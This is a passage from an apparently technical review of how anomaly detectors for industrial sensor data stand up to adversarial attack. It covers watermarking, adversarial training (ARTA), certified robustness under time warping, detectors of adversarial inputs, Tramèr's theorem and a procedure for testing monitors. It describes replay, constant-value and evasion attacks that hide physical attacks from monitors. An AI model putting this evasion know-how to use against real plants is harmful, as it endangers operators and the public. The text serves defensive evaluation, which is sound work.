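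Watermarking does little against an attacker who reads the current values and adds a slow bias, because the altered readings still contain the right response to the watermark. An attacker who can also read the commands and has a model of the process can calculate s_k and add it to invented readings. A Gaussian watermark needs an actuator that can move by small amounts, so it can't be applied through a pump that is either on or off.

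### Training against sparse perturbations

Hardened detectors assume that false readings will arrive and try to limit what they can achieve. Hojjati and Armanfard (2026), in *ARTA*, train two neural networks against each other. One is an autoencoder that scores a stretch of readings by its reconstruction error. The other chooses a mask, with a value m_t between 0 and 1 for each time step, and replaces the readings x_t with

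$$\tilde{x}_t = m_t\,x_t + (1-m_t)\,b$$

where b holds each sensor's mean over that stretch. The mask generator tries to raise the anomaly score with a change to only a few time steps, and the autoencoder learns to keep the score low for both the original and the altered data. After training, the operator discards the generator. The printed formula penalises the sum of the mask values, which would reward replacing more of the data, the reverse of what the text describes.

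Hojjati and Armanfard tested the method on ten multivariate data sets from the TSB-AD benchmark, including records of computer servers and human activity. Their main measure, VUS-PR, summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and allows for small errors in timing. A perfect detector scores 1. The averages over the ten data sets, without attack, were:

| Detector | Average VUS-PR | Average F1 |
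|---|---|---|
| ARTA | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| FOLD, a model of accumulated stress | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| TSPulse, a small pretrained network | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| PCA | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| ARTA's autoencoder without the generator | 0.23 | not reported |

Training against the generator clearly improved the autoencoder. ARTA had the highest VUS-PR on seven of the ten data sets, but PCA matched it on two of those, and ARTA's lead over PCA in F1 was small.

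ARTA's robustness tests used random noise, not adversarial changes, so there are no scores under attack. As noise was added to the readings, ARTA's performance fell more slowly than that of three other detectors. Its training also addresses a different problem from evasion. The generator raises the anomaly score of normal data, as an attacker who wants false alarms would. An attacker hiding a physical attack has to lower the score of abnormal data, which the training doesn't cover. The training might even help such an attacker, because it trains the detector to accept stretches in which every sensor sits at its mean, and Erba and Tippenhauer's constant-value attack sends readings of that kind.

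### A guarantee within a time-warping distance

*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof instead of a training method. Its guarantee uses dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance that lets series stretch or shift in time before they are compared. If a pulse in the middle of a window arrives two seconds late, the DTW distance from the original is zero, although the ordinary (Euclidean) distance may be large. In the main experiments, each window had 50 time steps and readings could shift by up to four steps.

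The method scores 1,000 copies of a window, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and uses the median score. If an attacker moves the window by a Euclidean distance of at most r, the new median must stay between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) percentiles of the original noisy scores, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With r = σ = 0.5, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the 16th percentile is still above the alarm threshold, no such change can suppress the alarm. The percentiles come from random samples, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

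To convert r into a DTW distance, the method works out how far each reading could move while staying within the range of its neighbours up to four steps away. If R is the combined length of these allowances and M is the largest one, the guaranteed DTW distance is

$$e = \sqrt{M^2+r^2-R^2}-M \quad \text{if } r>R, \text{ and otherwise } 0$$

This formula appears to overstate e. The proof assumes that the attacker exceeds the allowance at a single time step. If the attacker instead spreads the excess over all the steps in proportion to their allowances, the argument supports only e = r − R. With 50 steps, an allowance of 0.1 at each and r = 0.8, the published formula gives 0.29 and the corrected one gives 0.09.

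Liu, Alpcan and colleagues tested three detectors on eight data sets, and attacked one of the detectors on four of them with an existing DTW-based method. The attack could move each window by a DTW distance of up to 1.0. The scores are F1:

| Data | Undefended, no attack | DTW defence, no attack | Undefended, attacked | Euclidean defence, attacked | DTW defence, attacked | Average guaranteed distance |
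|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | 0.896 | 0.706 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 | 0.057 |
| Computer servers | 0.575 | 0.624 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 | 0.083 |
| Water | 0.516 | 0.598 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 | 0.070 |
| UCR-1 (one channel) | 0.682 | 0.949 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 | 0.177 |

The DTW defence did best under attack on all four. But the attack was 6 to 18 times larger than the average guaranteed distance, even by the published formula, so these scores only measure performance against that attack, and a stronger one could lower them. The guaranteed scores are lower. On SMAP, another of the data sets, the guaranteed F1 was about 0.5 for evasion attacks within a distance of 0.2, down from 0.96 without an attack.

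The F1 scores also use point adjustment, which can give even random alarms a high score. On the rover data, the defended detector scored higher under attack than without one, which suggests that scores vary widely between runs.

The guarantee covers only small changes. For the water data, an average distance of 0.070 allows a constant shift of about 0.01 in scaled units in one channel over the window. A concealment attack that replaces the whole window with a recording is usually far outside that distance. The guarantee also preserves the detector's wrong decisions, so anomalies that the detector misses remain undetected.

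### Detectors trained on attacked examples

Meskini and colleagues compared several ways of recognising adversarial inputs before they reach an anomaly detector. They used the electric-vehicle charging data described earlier and sensor readings from a simulated clean room. Four attacks, all designed on a substitute network, supplied the adversarial inputs. The ranges below cover the different attacks and, where relevant, the different anomaly detectors and settings:

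| Method | F1, vehicle charging | F1, clean room |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (decision trees) trained on attacked examples | 0.93–0.95 | 0.99 |
| Neural network trained on attacked examples | 0.85–0.92 | 0.62–0.66 |
| Reconstruction error of a generative network | 0.35–0.36 | 0.28 |
| Isolation forest, which looks for outliers | 0.33–0.34 | 0.40–0.42 |
| MANDA, a method from network intrusion detection | 0.22–0.44 | 0.00–0.57 |
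| Rounding or smoothing the input and comparing answers | 0.08–0.52 | 0.00–0.79 |

CatBoost was also fast, taking less than a ten-thousandth of a second per decision. It had trained on only two of the four attacks and recognised the other two equally well, but all four follow the gradient of the same kind of substitute network. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detectors in the table. The results support using CatBoost to filter known attack methods, but they don't show how well it would detect attacks optimised to evade it.

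### What a robust detector would imply

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves a theorem that makes near-perfect results like these easier to judge. A classifier that can reject inputs is robust at distance ε for an input x if it classifies x correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε of x. By the theorem, anyone with such a classifier can build one that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

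Suppose the new classifier receives an altered input x̂ within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier uses the detector's answer, which must be correct. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because x is such an input. By the triangle inequality, the input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's answer for that input is also correct.

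The search may be too slow to produce a useful classifier, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power. A claim of robust detection at ε should therefore be about as surprising as a claim of robust classification at ε/2, which researchers have studied more rigorously.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers better than any known at the time. One was Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector, whose reported results implied at least 81% robust accuracy when each pixel could change by 20 levels out of 255. By the theorem, a classifier should then reach 81% at 10 levels, but the best one reached 59%. According to Tramèr, the main reason for such implausible claims is that most of the papers tested only fixed attacks. This is consistent with the 2026 adaptive attack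 that cut a similar detector's success from 100% to zero. The reported figures for detectors and classifiers with mathematical guarantees agree closely with the theorem. For example, one detector guaranteed 37% accuracy at 8 levels, and one classifier guaranteed 39% at 4.

The same reasoning applies to CatBoost's F1 of 0.99. Meskini and colleagues tested changes of up to 0.91, on a scale where each feature apparently runs from 0 to 1. A detector that resisted every attack of that size would imply that a classifier could stay accurate while every continuous feature moved by almost half its range. That isn't credible, so the score must be specific to the attacks tested.

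The theorem doesn't apply directly to a monitor trained only on normal data, which has no classes to tell apart, or to DTW, which doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. A simpler check works for any distance measure. If two genuine readings require different answers and the detector accepts both, an attacker can replace one with the other. No detector that accepts both can be robust to a change of that size, and a paper that reports such robustness used too weak an attack.

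### How to test a monitor

The tester should first state which channels the attacker can read and write, what the attacker knows about the monitor, and whether the false readings also reach the controller. Results for one set of channels are weak evidence about another, so the tester should repeat the attack for each controller an attacker might take over.

The tester should fit the model, set the threshold and check the false-alarm rate each on normal data from a separate period. The tester shouldn't use the attacks to choose channels, an autoencoder's code width or the threshold, because an operator won't have those attacks in advance.

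The tester should try replay and constant-value attacks first, since they take the attacker almost no effort. The tester should then search for readings that do harm while keeping the score below the threshold, which was not the aim of Kravchik and Shabtai's search. The search has to include every part of the defence, such as the noise in a smoothed detector, the conditional tests on each channel or the running total in a detector with memory. The tester also has to repeat the search whenever the threshold changes.

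A search for attacks that evade the detector may fail only because the search is poor. The tester can check this by giving the attacker control of every channel and a long recording of normal data. Without authentication or a watermark, the attacker can replay the recording, and the detection rate should fall to about the false-alarm rate. If the search can't find an attack with a similarly low detection rate, its failures in other tests aren't evidence of security.

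An evaluation should report the worst harm any of the attacks achieved, in physical units, at a stated false-alarm rate. For the tank with no natural return, that was 31 cm in a minute against the single-reading chi-squared test and about 4 cm against the averaged test. An operator can compare those figures with the height of the tank, which isn't possible with an AUROC or F1 score.

The tester should run per-channel limits, D² and PCA on the same data and at the same false-alarm rate as the neural network, and attack them just as hard. PCA's performance on SWaT and in the ARTA comparison shows that a neural network's advantage can be small even before anyone attacks the detector. If the worst harm an attacker can do is no smaller with the network than with the simpler monitors, the operator has no security reason to install it.
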